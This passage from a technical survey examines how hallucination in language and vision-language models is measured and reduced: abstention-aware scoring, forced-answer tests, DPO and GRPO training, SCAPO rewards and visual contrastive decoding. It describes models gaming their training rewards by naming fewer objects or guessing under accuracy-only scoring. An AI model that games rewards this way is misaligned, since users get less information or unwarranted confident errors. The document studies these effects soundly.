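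The number of facts in a model's answers can fall without any loss of correct content, because the count includes false facts. Suppose a model goes from 40 facts per answer, 80 per cent of them supported, to 25 facts, 96 per cent supported. It has dropped seven false facts and eight true ones. If the total had instead fallen to 33, with 32 still supported, the model would have dropped only false facts.

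Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, made this distinction for text. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, by rewarding answers that contained no errors, then tested it by asking for biographies. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the missing claims were false.

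Claim counts have weaknesses too. Chen and colleagues used one language model to extract the claims and another to check them against retrieved passages, so a true claim could count as false if the passages did not mention it. Trivial correct claims also count as much as important ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on the share of supported claims, it tended to write general statements that were easy to verify.

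The method of averaging can also change the result. Calculated from the average claim counts, the share of false claims fell from 71 to 37 per cent, but Chen and colleagues report a fall from 76.2 to 45.8 per cent. They probably calculated a rate for each answer and then averaged the rates, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one.

### Why scoring accuracy alone rewards guessing

The simplest way for a model to avoid a false answer to a short factual question is not to answer. Most benchmarks count not answering as a failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages models to guess.

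Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pre-training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Developers could later train the model to say "I don't know" instead, but ordinary scoring gives them a reason not to.

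Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing then scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being correct, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday at random. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, mathematics tests and SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

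A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)k$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 90 per cent requires 9. For 75 per cent the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy. Some school examinations have long used the same idea. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point gives blind guessing an average score of zero.

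Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in each question. Otherwise the question doesn't specify how cautious a model should be, and the ranking depends on an undisclosed penalty. A stated threshold would also help to identify withholding. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 90 per cent but answers it correctly at zero, it was able to answer both times.

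Their argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from this incentive, and they ran no training experiment to measure that. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that some trade-off would remain under any scoring rule. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

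### Right, wrong and abstained answers

Reporting three numbers instead of one makes the effect of caution visible. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

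The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.04 points per error would give the two models equal scores, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4 per cent by the formula above. Anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer with a one-in-twenty chance of being right is better served by gpt-5-thinking-mini. Because the models are different, the table can't show whether the newer one lost any correct answers by being more cautious.

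For current frontier models, the most useful source is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50 per cent. In early November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.1, and hallucination rate and net score for Gemini 4 Carbon. The other figures below are calculated from these and are approximate.

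| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly answered (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model listed, and Carbon had the highest net score. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon only when the penalty for an error is below about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35 per cent.

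Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate in this table by dividing wrong answers by all answers that were not fully correct, including abstentions. Fable 5.1's rate of 69 per cent means that when it did not give a correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one, although it was wrong on only 22 per cent of all questions. A model that answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly and the rest wrongly would have a rate of 100 per cent.

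A very low rate can be just as misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1 per cent, but that figure alone does not show how many questions the model could answer.

Newer models have since appeared, and on 17 November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Frontier models have improved greatly on this kind of test. When the first version came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions have changed since, but version 1.1 dropped those that had become too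 easy, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

Some leaderboards have also moved towards the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main index (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Fewer hallucinations can therefore raise a model's overall ranking, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported for that model. A separate Artificial Analysis index uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and adds an option to decline.

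### Forcing an answer

Counting abstentions does not show whether the model could have answered. To find out, researchers can ask the model the same questions twice, first allowing "I don't know" and then telling it to give its best guess. Its accuracy when told to guess is called forced-answer accuracy.

Chen and colleagues did this before and after training Qwen3-8B. They tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The shares of correct answers and abstentions in the table follow from their reported error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions. All figures are percentages.

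| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 |

When the model could abstain, its share of right answers fell by 2.4 points on PopQA and 4.6 on GPQA. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy did not fall on either test, which is good evidence that it kept its knowledge and withheld a few correct answers. A benchmark that counted only right answers would still record the drop as an alignment tax.

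The table also allows a rough check of which questions the model declined, and they were mostly ones it could not answer. After training, the model abstained on 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions, and forcing it to answer raised its share of right answers by 2.6 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it guessed right on only about 5 per cent of the questions it had declined. On GPQA the equivalent figure is 17 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing among four options.

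Forcing a model to answer can make it seem to know less or more than it does. A model trained to abstain may keep declining even when told to guess, so the test underestimates its knowledge. On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses can hide part of a loss. If training erased the answers to 10 per cent of four-option questions, blind guessing would recover 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on average. Forcing an answer also makes no sense when a question has none, a case that the AbstentionBench benchmark covers.

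### Testing general ability

Many papers on vision-language models use general benchmarks to check for damage to other skills, but these benchmarks mostly measure perception and could miss a loss of reasoning.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| MME, perception part | Objects, counts, positions, colours, scenes, landmarks and printed text | Yes or no |
| MME, cognition part | Common sense, arithmetic, translation and code | Yes or no |
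| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | Short answer |
| MMBench | A mixture of perception and reasoning | Multiple choice |
| MM-Vet | Recognition, reading, knowledge, spatial relations and some mathematics | Free text, marked by an AI judge |
| MMMU | University-level knowledge and reasoning with images | Mostly multiple choice |
| GSM8K, MATH500, AIME | Mathematics | Final answer |
| HumanEval, MBPP, SWE-bench | Programming | Code that must pass tests |

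Papers on hallucination often report only the perception score from MME, or only its tasks on the existence, number, position and colour of objects. In Yu and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5, a decoding method called OPERA raised the perception score from 1,407 to 1,474 but lowered the cognition score from 335 to 311. The total rose, so reporting only the total or the perception score would have hidden the loss. Even the cognition tasks are a light test of reasoning, since a yes-or-no answer requires no written working. MMMU is harder, and a version called MMMU-Pro removes shortcuts that let models guess the answer. Text-only tests of mathematics and code are still needed, because training on images could also damage those abilities.

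A benchmark also has to be suitably difficult. LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.7 out of 100 on the mathematics part of MM-Vet, both with and without DAC. A score that low can't fall much further, so the lack of change is weak evidence that DAC did no harm. Very easy tests can also miss harm, because a model can get worse at hard problems and still solve easy ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the hardest GPQA questions from its main index in September because frontier models had saturated them, and it now classes MATH500 and AIME 2025 as legacy tests. These tests remain useful for the smaller open models in most hallucination research.

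Scores from AI judges are hard to compare between papers. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 open-ended questions about images, Yu and colleagues reported a score of 89.9 for unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Long and colleagues reported 69.7. The most likely cause is a difference in judges or marking instructions.

Averages can hide a loss of helpfulness too. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to increase the share of its claims that were supported, its average over ten general benchmarks fell only from 61.6 to 59.6. Its mathematics and coding scores barely changed, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares open-ended answers for quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. This suggests that the model kept most of its abilities but gave less useful answers.

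## Training vision-language models to hallucinate less

Developers mainly use two methods to reduce hallucination in vision-language models: preference optimisation on pairs of captions, and on-policy reinforcement learning on the model's own captions. Both can sharply lower the hallucination rate, but some versions also make the model describe less of the image, and others make it worse at answering direct questions.

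### Learning from pairs of captions

DPO needs little adjustment for images because the picture becomes part of the prompt. DPO-based methods differ mainly in where they get their preference data. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected results for many of these methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *PEA-DPO*. The figures below are percentages from AMBER's captioning test, and mPEA-DPO is their own method.

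| Method | Source of the preferences | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 7.8 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | People comparing the model's answers | 9.7 | 53.2 |
| HA-DPO | Rejected answers with hallucinations inserted | 6.7 | 49.8 |
| mDPO | Pairs of answers, plus pairs of intact and blank pictures | 4.4 | 52.4 |
| RLAIF-V | Other open AI models | 3.0 | 50.4 |
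| OPA-DPO | Expert-revised answers, which the model first learns to imitate | 2.2 | 47.9 |
| mPEA-DPO | Pairs of answers, plus pairs of intact and partly masked pictures | 1.9 | 46.7 |

LLaVA-RLHF, one of the earliest attempts, increased hallucination on this test. The two methods with the lowest hallucination rates also have the lowest coverage, meaning they name the smallest share of the objects present. But mDPO cut the hallucination rate by more than 40 per cent while slightly increasing coverage, so preference training does not have to reduce coverage.

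Training on pairs of pictures addresses a weakness of ordinary DPO, which compares two answers about the same picture. A model can widen the margin between those answers by learning which wording people prefer, without using the picture. Feng and colleagues therefore hid a random 9 per cent of each picture, repeated this 30 times, and kept the version that CLIP, an image-comparison model, rated least like the original. They then trained LLaVA to give the good answer a higher probability with the intact picture than with the masked one. Their loss falls to zero once the gap reaches a set target, so training doesn't keep trying to widen it, as ordinary DPO does.

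Feng and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to a slightly conservative strategy of avoiding uncertain statements. They argue that shorter answers do not explain why their model hallucinates less, because on another test its coverage was close to or above that of two rival methods. But they did not include the original LLaVA in that comparison, so omission may still explain part of the reduction.

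Another weakness is that other models or people often write the pairs, so the errors in them may not be ones the trained model makes. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason fixed sets of pairs guide learning poorly, and has the model generate its own pairs instead.

### How much of the gain comes from naming fewer objects

Alongside RLAIF-V, Lee examined three other published versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: HA-DPO, CSR (in which the model scores its own answers) and CHAIR-DPO (which builds its pairs from CHAIR scores). On COCO photographs, all four had lower hallucination rates than the original but also lower coverage, at between 65.1 and 76.2 per cent compared with 80.5 per cent.

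To see how much of the improvement came from naming fewer objects, Lee made the original model stop earlier, by making the end-of-text token more likely, until its coverage matched that of each trained version. On two separate sets of 500 photographs, early stopping alone reproduced between 58 and 86 per cent of the fall in hallucination for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. HA-DPO's improvement was small and was no longer measurable at equal coverage. The other three still hallucinated less than the original model at equal coverage, with RLAIF-V's rate four to five points lower.

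The original model's captions named nearly half of the objects that each of the three trained versions missed. About 40 per cent of the objects that only the original named were in the picture, compared with 73 per cent of all the objects it named. Training therefore removed mostly mentions of objects that weren't there, but also many mentions of objects that were.

Lee tried to restore the real objects that the trained models had left out of their captions, without retraining. If the original model had named an object with enough confidence, a program added a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" to the trained model's caption. Coverage returned to within a point of the original model's, but more than half of the added objects were false. When each kind of object was counted once per caption, CHAIR-DPO's hallucination rate rose from 7.6 to 25.0 per cent, just below the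 original model's 26.9. RLAIF-V's rate was lower, at 21.6 per cent. The original model evidently still has much of the missing information, but its confidence does not reliably separate real objects from false ones.

### Why one score for a whole caption rewards omission

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of second-hand errors because the model learns from its own captions. The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each picture, the model writes a group of captions, often eight, and a program or another AI model gives each one a reward R. GRPO then calculates how far each reward lies from the group's average:

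$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

This number, the advantage, applies to every token in caption i. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The earlier photograph shows a person, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a car. If the reward is the share of named objects that are real, a caption that names the person, the dog, the frisbee and an invented chair earns 0.75, and one that names only the person and the dog earns 1. In a group of these two captions, the advantages are −1 and +1. Training therefore makes both "chair" and "frisbee" less likely in the first caption, although the frisbee is in the photograph.

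Some of this unfairness averages out over many captions, since "frisbee" also appears in captions with no errors. But the reward still gives the model no incentive to mention the frisbee, because a caption with no false objects already earns the maximum reward.

Incomplete annotations make this worse. If the reward also gives credit for coverage but the list of objects doesn't include lamp posts, a caption that correctly mentions one gets no credit for it. When Long and colleagues sampled captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they could check an average of only 2.7 objects per caption using COCO's labels, compared to 5.1 using their own longer list.

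*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write long captions. In one version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more important facts, especially when Gemini had no reference caption. The average score on Capability, a captioning benchmark that covers details such as colour, number and position, fell from 69.5 to 65.8.

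*ClaimDiff-RL* addressed this by having Gemini list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, check each one against the picture, and count false claims and omissions as separate errors. The Capability average then rose to 71.5. Hallucinations still traded off against missing facts, depending on how the errors were weighted. Captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts with equal weights, and 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 missing facts with heavier penalties for serious errors. Gemini supplied both the training reward and these counts, so the model may partly have learned Gemini's biases, although human experts agreed with 87 per cent of the judgements they checked.

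### The comparison on Qwen2.5-VL

Long and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of training methods on a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the preference methods, they built pairs from the model's own answers and had a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, label them. For the reinforcement learning methods, they used the same object labels and training settings throughout. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO, and SCAPO is Long and colleagues' own method. The caption score combines accuracy and coverage, and the last column gives accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

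| Method | Caption score, AMBER | Caption score, COCO | Yes-or-no accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 83.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 84.1 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4 |

GRPO and its variants lowered the caption score because they cut coverage so much. Under the longer list of objects, DAPO's caption score on COCO fell from 64.2 to 33.3. If its captions contained no false objects, that score would correspond to coverage of 20 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for the original model. GRPO and DAPO were also the two methods that reduced the number of facts per detailed answer, from 41.6 to 31.7 and 24.3 respectively.

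Yet accuracy on the yes-or-no questions barely changed, falling 0.1 points with GRPO and 0.8 with DAPO. A model that could no longer recognise objects would probably have done worse, so the two methods seem to have mainly taught the model to withhold content.

DPO had the opposite effect, raising caption scores slightly but lowering yes-or-no accuracy by 12.1 points. On PhD, another set of questions designed to provoke hallucination, its overall score fell from 66.6 to 61.0. This could be a loss of ability or a shift in how often the model answers yes. Long and colleagues report only accuracy for DPO on the AMBER questions, which is not enough to tell the two apart.

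The ranking deserves some caution because the developers of SCAPO, the top-ranked method, ran the comparison and tested only one model. They used SCAPO's training settings for the competing reinforcement learning methods, which might have done better with their own settings. They also don't give a formula for the reward used with GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and the choice of reward strongly affects whether a model omits things.

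Some of the results agree with tests in other papers. On the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, *SARGO* found that mDPO, OPA-DPO and SymMPO all reduced hallucination on AMBER but lowered coverage from 74.2 per cent to 66.6–68.8 per cent.

### A reward for each part of a sentence

SCAPO (Subsentence-level Credit Assignment for on-Policy Optimization) starts with better labels, then scores each part of a sentence separately. Credit assignment means deciding which parts of an answer deserve its reward or penalty.

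To make the labels, Long and colleagues collected the objects that Qwen2.5-VL mentioned in its captions of 5,000 photographs from COCO's training set. GPT-5.5 grouped these into a draft list, which the researchers edited down to 160 kinds of object with 894 names. Qwen3.6-27B then decided whether each kind was visible in each photograph, making about 800,000 decisions. For confusing cases, such as chairs and benches, the researchers wrote special instructions and repeated the labelling. The finished dataset, DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence), marks an average of 10.75 kinds of object as present in each photograph. Because it also marks absences, a program can check any listed object in a new caption by looking it up.

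During training, the model writes eight captions for each picture, and a program divides each caption into parts of sentences. With the settings in the experiments, the reward for each part is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names any absent object} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no listed object} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a present object for the first time} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats present objects} \end{cases}$$

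The first condition takes priority, so a true object cannot make up for a false one in the same part. For the photograph of the person, dog and frisbee, a caption might earn these rewards:

| Part of the caption | Reward |
|---|---|
| A man throws a frisbee, | +1 |
| his dog jumps beside a chair, | −1 |
| the dog is brown, | 0 |
| and the mood is relaxed. | −0.1 |

Each reward applies only to the tokens in its own part, and the algorithm uses it directly as the advantage, without comparing it with the rewards for other captions. The invented chair no longer lowers the reward for the frisbee, though it still lowers the reward for the dog. The small penalty for parts with no listed objects discourages the model from replacing risky details with vague remarks. The method also uses a KL penalty.

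SCAPO's rewards also encourage the model to mention any new object that is more likely than not to be present. If the object has probability p of being present, a part that names only that object earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 50 per cent. A penalty of one point per error sets the same threshold for factual questions.

The results fit that incentive. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0 to 73.2 per cent, while the hallucination rate fell only from 4.9 to 4.8 per cent. On COCO, coverage rose from 64.3 to 73.7 per cent and the hallucination rate fell from 15.1 to 13.4 per cent. The COCO figures imply that both the original and the trained model invented about 11.4 objects for every 100 present. SCAPO made the captions more informative and slightly raised the share of correct objects, but it did not reduce the number of false ones. A developer who wanted fewer false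 objects could presumably raise the penalty and accept somewhat lower coverage.

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions about images, and an AI judge marks the answers. The share of answers with hallucinations fell from 39.6 to 33.3 per cent, a drop of six answers. Long and colleagues also used this benchmark to test the parts of the reward separately. Without the penalty for empty parts, the model hallucinated in one more answer, which is too small a difference to show whether that penalty matters.

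The choice of labels had a clearer effect. When Long and colleagues trained SCAPO with COCO's labels instead of DOPA's, coverage of COCO's own objects rose to 78.8 per cent, higher than with DOPA. But coverage under the longer list rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent after training with DOPA. The model had learned to mention the objects it was rewarded for mentioning. AMBER is a more independent test because its labels come from elsewhere. Coverage there reached 66.1 per cent with COCO's labels and 73.2 per cent with DOPA's.

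SCAPO's training contributes little to its lead on yes-or-no questions. The SCAPO model first writes a description of the picture, then answers using both the picture and the description. When the original model did the same, its accuracy rose from 83.9 to 86.9 per cent, and SCAPO training added only another 0.5 points. On the newer Qwen3-VL, where Long and colleagues compared SCAPO only with the original model, the AMBER caption score rose from 76.0 to 78.8, less than half the gain on Qwen2.5-VL.

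### Whether the reward or its distribution causes the omissions

Long and colleagues attribute the omissions to missing labels and to giving a whole caption one shared advantage. Their further experiments suggest that the content of the reward matters at least as much. In two runs, they gave each caption a single reward. When it only penalised the hallucination rate, that rate fell to 4 per cent and coverage dropped steeply. When it was based on the caption score instead, coverage rose, but so did the hallucination rate, to 17 per cent.

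*ClaimDiff-RL* supports the same conclusion. Its method still combines all the errors into one reward for the whole caption, but the captions did not collapse in length as they did under a single overall score, because the reward counted omissions.

*SARGO* comes closest to separating the two explanations. Its reward compares each new caption with one the model wrote before training. A caption that covers fewer real objects than the old one loses part of its credit for accuracy, and one that covers more earns extra. Ordinary GRPO with this reward kept coverage on AMBER within three points of the original for all three models tested, and coverage rose slightly for one. But hallucination fell only modestly, for example from 8.0 to 7.2 per cent on Qwen3-VL-4B.

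The full SARGO method keeps that reward but changes how much of it each token receives. The model scores its own caption twice, once normally and once with the picture's annotations and reference captions added to the prompt. A token that becomes more probable with the added information is probably correct, so it receives more of the reward if the caption is good and less of the penalty if the caption is bad. This lowered the hallucination rate from 7.2 to 3.9 per cent and raised coverage from 71.5 to 76.2, two points above the original model.

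These experiments suggest that rewarding coverage prevents most of the omissions, and that finer credit assignment lets training remove errors without losing true content. SARGO's token weights also add information from the annotations to training, so part of the improvement may come from that information.

Researchers disagree about how finely to assign credit within an answer. *SD-GRPO* (2026) observes that most reinforcement learning for vision-language models gives one score per answer, a practice inherited from tasks with a single checkable answer. *BALTO* (2026) scores individual tokens, penalising hallucinated ones and rewarding correct factual ones, and balances the two within each answer. *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scores whole paragraphs, on the grounds that smaller units break up a chain of reasoning and make the signal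 noisy. Long and colleagues had similar trouble when they assigned credit object by object in captions: training became unstable, and hallucination rose along with coverage. The best unit probably depends on the task, because a clause in a caption can be true or false by itself, while a step in an argument often depends on the steps before it.

### Effects on general ability

Long and colleagues also tested SCAPO for an alignment tax on five general benchmarks. The MMBench figures use its stricter scoring method.

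| Benchmark | Original model | After SCAPO |
|---|---|---|
| MME, perception part | 1,717.8 | 1,728.2 |
| MME, cognition part | 625.7 | 635.4 |
| MMBench | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| MMMU | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| MM-Vet | 65.9 | 66.0 |

None of these changes is large, and the unchanged MMMU score is the most useful sign that reasoning did not get worse. But the table omits the methods with the worst side effects, so it cannot show whether GRPO and DAPO also damaged general ability, or whether DPO's problem with yes-or-no questions extends to other tasks.

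The clearest sign of lost ability comes from Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*. They studied models trained with ordinary DPO on 180,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Automatic methods produced the rejected answers, either by weakening the image or by having a language model insert errors. The table shows percentage accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about the contents of photographs, and SEED-Bench, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions about images.

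| Model | Test | Original | Ordinary DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | GQA | 63.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | SEED-Bench | 67.5 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | GQA | 59.6 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | SEED-Bench | 75.8 | 73.7 | 75.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 described images more fully after ordinary DPO, with its coverage on AMBER rising from 51.0 to 58.4 per cent. Its LLaVA-Bench score also rose, from 63.8 to 70.5. It wrote better captions but did worse on short questions, as Qwen2.5-VL did in Long and colleagues' comparison.

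Qiu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting on easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the margin on these pairs long after the model has learned to tell the answers apart. DA-DPO estimates how easy each pair is from the scores that CIP and LLaVA give the two answers, and multiplies β by a number that ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest. When β is doubled, a pair reaches the same loss at half the margin, so training stops widening the margin sooner. DA-DPO recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in five of the six rows. It also reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on AMBER further, from 5.5 to 4.3 per cent.

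Part of the fall on GQA may be a measurement artefact. GQA answers are meant to be short, so a model that has become wordier could lose marks even when it recognises the right answer. This problem is less likely to affect SEED-Bench, where the questions are multiple-choice. A single loss of general ability would not explain the results either, because the two scores did not always move together. When Qiu and colleagues discarded the easiest half of the pairs and used ordinary DPO on the rest, GQA accuracy rose from 45.3 to 56.3 per cent while SEED-Bench accuracy fell from about 58 to 52.

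The amount and type of data seem to matter too. With two other preference sets of 10,000 pairs each, ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by at most 2.6 points on either test.

Fine-tuning on captions can harm a model even before any training against hallucination. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, training Qwen3-VL-32B to imitate Gemini's long captions lowered its average on five tests of visual questions from 66.9 to 58.2 per cent. Its score on HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution images, fell from 74.5 to 53.5. Reinforcement learning with a detailed reward for accurate captions then raised the average to 63.5. When the researchers skipped imitation and used a more cautious form of that reward on the original model, the average rose slightly, to 67.5, so the harm came from the narrow imitation.

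Other papers report small changes. SARGO raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMStar from 55.4 to 56.8 per cent and improved its MME total. Feng and colleagues' method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMStar score from 30.3 to 32.8 but lowered its MMMU test score from 35.3 to 33.4. Both MMMU scores are low for a mostly multiple-choice test, so LLaVA had little reasoning ability to lose on it.

Another approach is to train the model to reject false premises. In *PostAlign*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-1.5 to produce a special token when the object in a question is not in the picture. On HaloQuest, a set of questions that invite hallucination, this raised accuracy on questions with false premises from 9.9 to 33.2 per cent. Accuracy on visually difficult questions also rose, from 33.9 to 38.3 per cent, so the model was not simply rejecting more questions of every kind. Wu and colleagues report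 that the model kept its general reasoning ability, based on tests with MME, MMBench and VQAv2 (a set of everyday questions about photographs).

Few of these tests require much reasoning. Of the seven papers that report general benchmarks, only Long and colleagues' and Feng and colleagues' include MMMU. Lee's paper and *SARGO* use MMStar, which contains some logic and mathematics, while the other three rely mainly on questions about what a picture shows. None of the seven includes a text-only test of mathematics or programming, and all of them train models that answer without a long reasoning stage. A method could therefore pass all of these tests and still weaken the language model's ability to work through hard problems.

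## Suppressing hallucination while the text is being generated

Some methods change how the software chooses each word without changing the model's weights. They can't permanently remove an ability, because switching them off restores the original model. While they are on, however, they can make answers worse by steering the model away from correct words.

Contrastive decoding is the most studied of these methods. It compares the model's word scores with those of a weakened version and favours words that score higher in the full version. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) traces the idea to text-only work from 2023 that contrasted a large language model with a small one. For vision-language models, the weakened version is usually the same model given a corrupted input.

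### Visual contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) assumes that a model with a poor view of a picture falls back on what usually goes together in text. For each new token, the software takes these steps:

1. It runs the model on the real image and records the score of every possible token.
2. It runs the model again on a copy of the image with noise added.
3. It subtracts the noisy-image scores from the real-image scores and adds the difference, multiplied by a strength α, to the real-image scores.
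4. It discards any token whose probability with the real image is less than a fraction β of the most probable token's.
5. It chooses from the tokens that remain.

For a token w, a real image v and a noisy copy v′, the combined score is

$$s(w) = \ell(w \mid v) + \alpha\,[\ell(w \mid v) - \ell(w \mid v')]$$

where ℓ is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Common settings are α = 1 and β = 0.1.

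The subtraction can also lower the score of a correct word. Suppose a photograph shows a man on a chair, and the caption so far reads "A man at a desk sits on a". The scores below are invented.

| Next word | Score, real image | Score, noisy image | Difference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair (correct) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| stool | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| saddle | −1.0 | −6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

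With ordinary decoding, "chair" has a probability of 62 per cent, "stool" 37 per cent and "saddle" 1 per cent. After the subtraction, "saddle" has the highest score, which is why VCD needs the cut-off rule in step 4. The rule removes "saddle" because its original probability is less than a tenth of that of "chair". But "stool" is now more likely than "chair", whose probability has dropped to 43 per cent. The words "at a desk sits on a" make "chair" likely even when the picture is barely visible, so VCD lowers its score as if it were a guess.

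Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, give the general condition. VCD changes the lead of a correct word A over a wrong word B by

$$\alpha(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

where Δ is the difference between a word's two scores. The correct word gains only if spoiling the image hurts it more than it hurts the wrong one. In the example the change is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, which turns a lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.3. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of 116 works, similarly warns that when an image is ambiguous, suppressing language knowledge can remove a useful inference.

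VCD also slows generation, because the model runs twice for every token. Yu and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds per token on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 37 for greedy decoding.

### Higher accuracy from more yes answers

VCD is known largely for its results on POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is in a picture. Yin and colleagues examined where VCD's improvement on POPE comes from, using LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. They also tested the model on the noisy images alone. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracy and the share of yes answers, and all figures are percentages.

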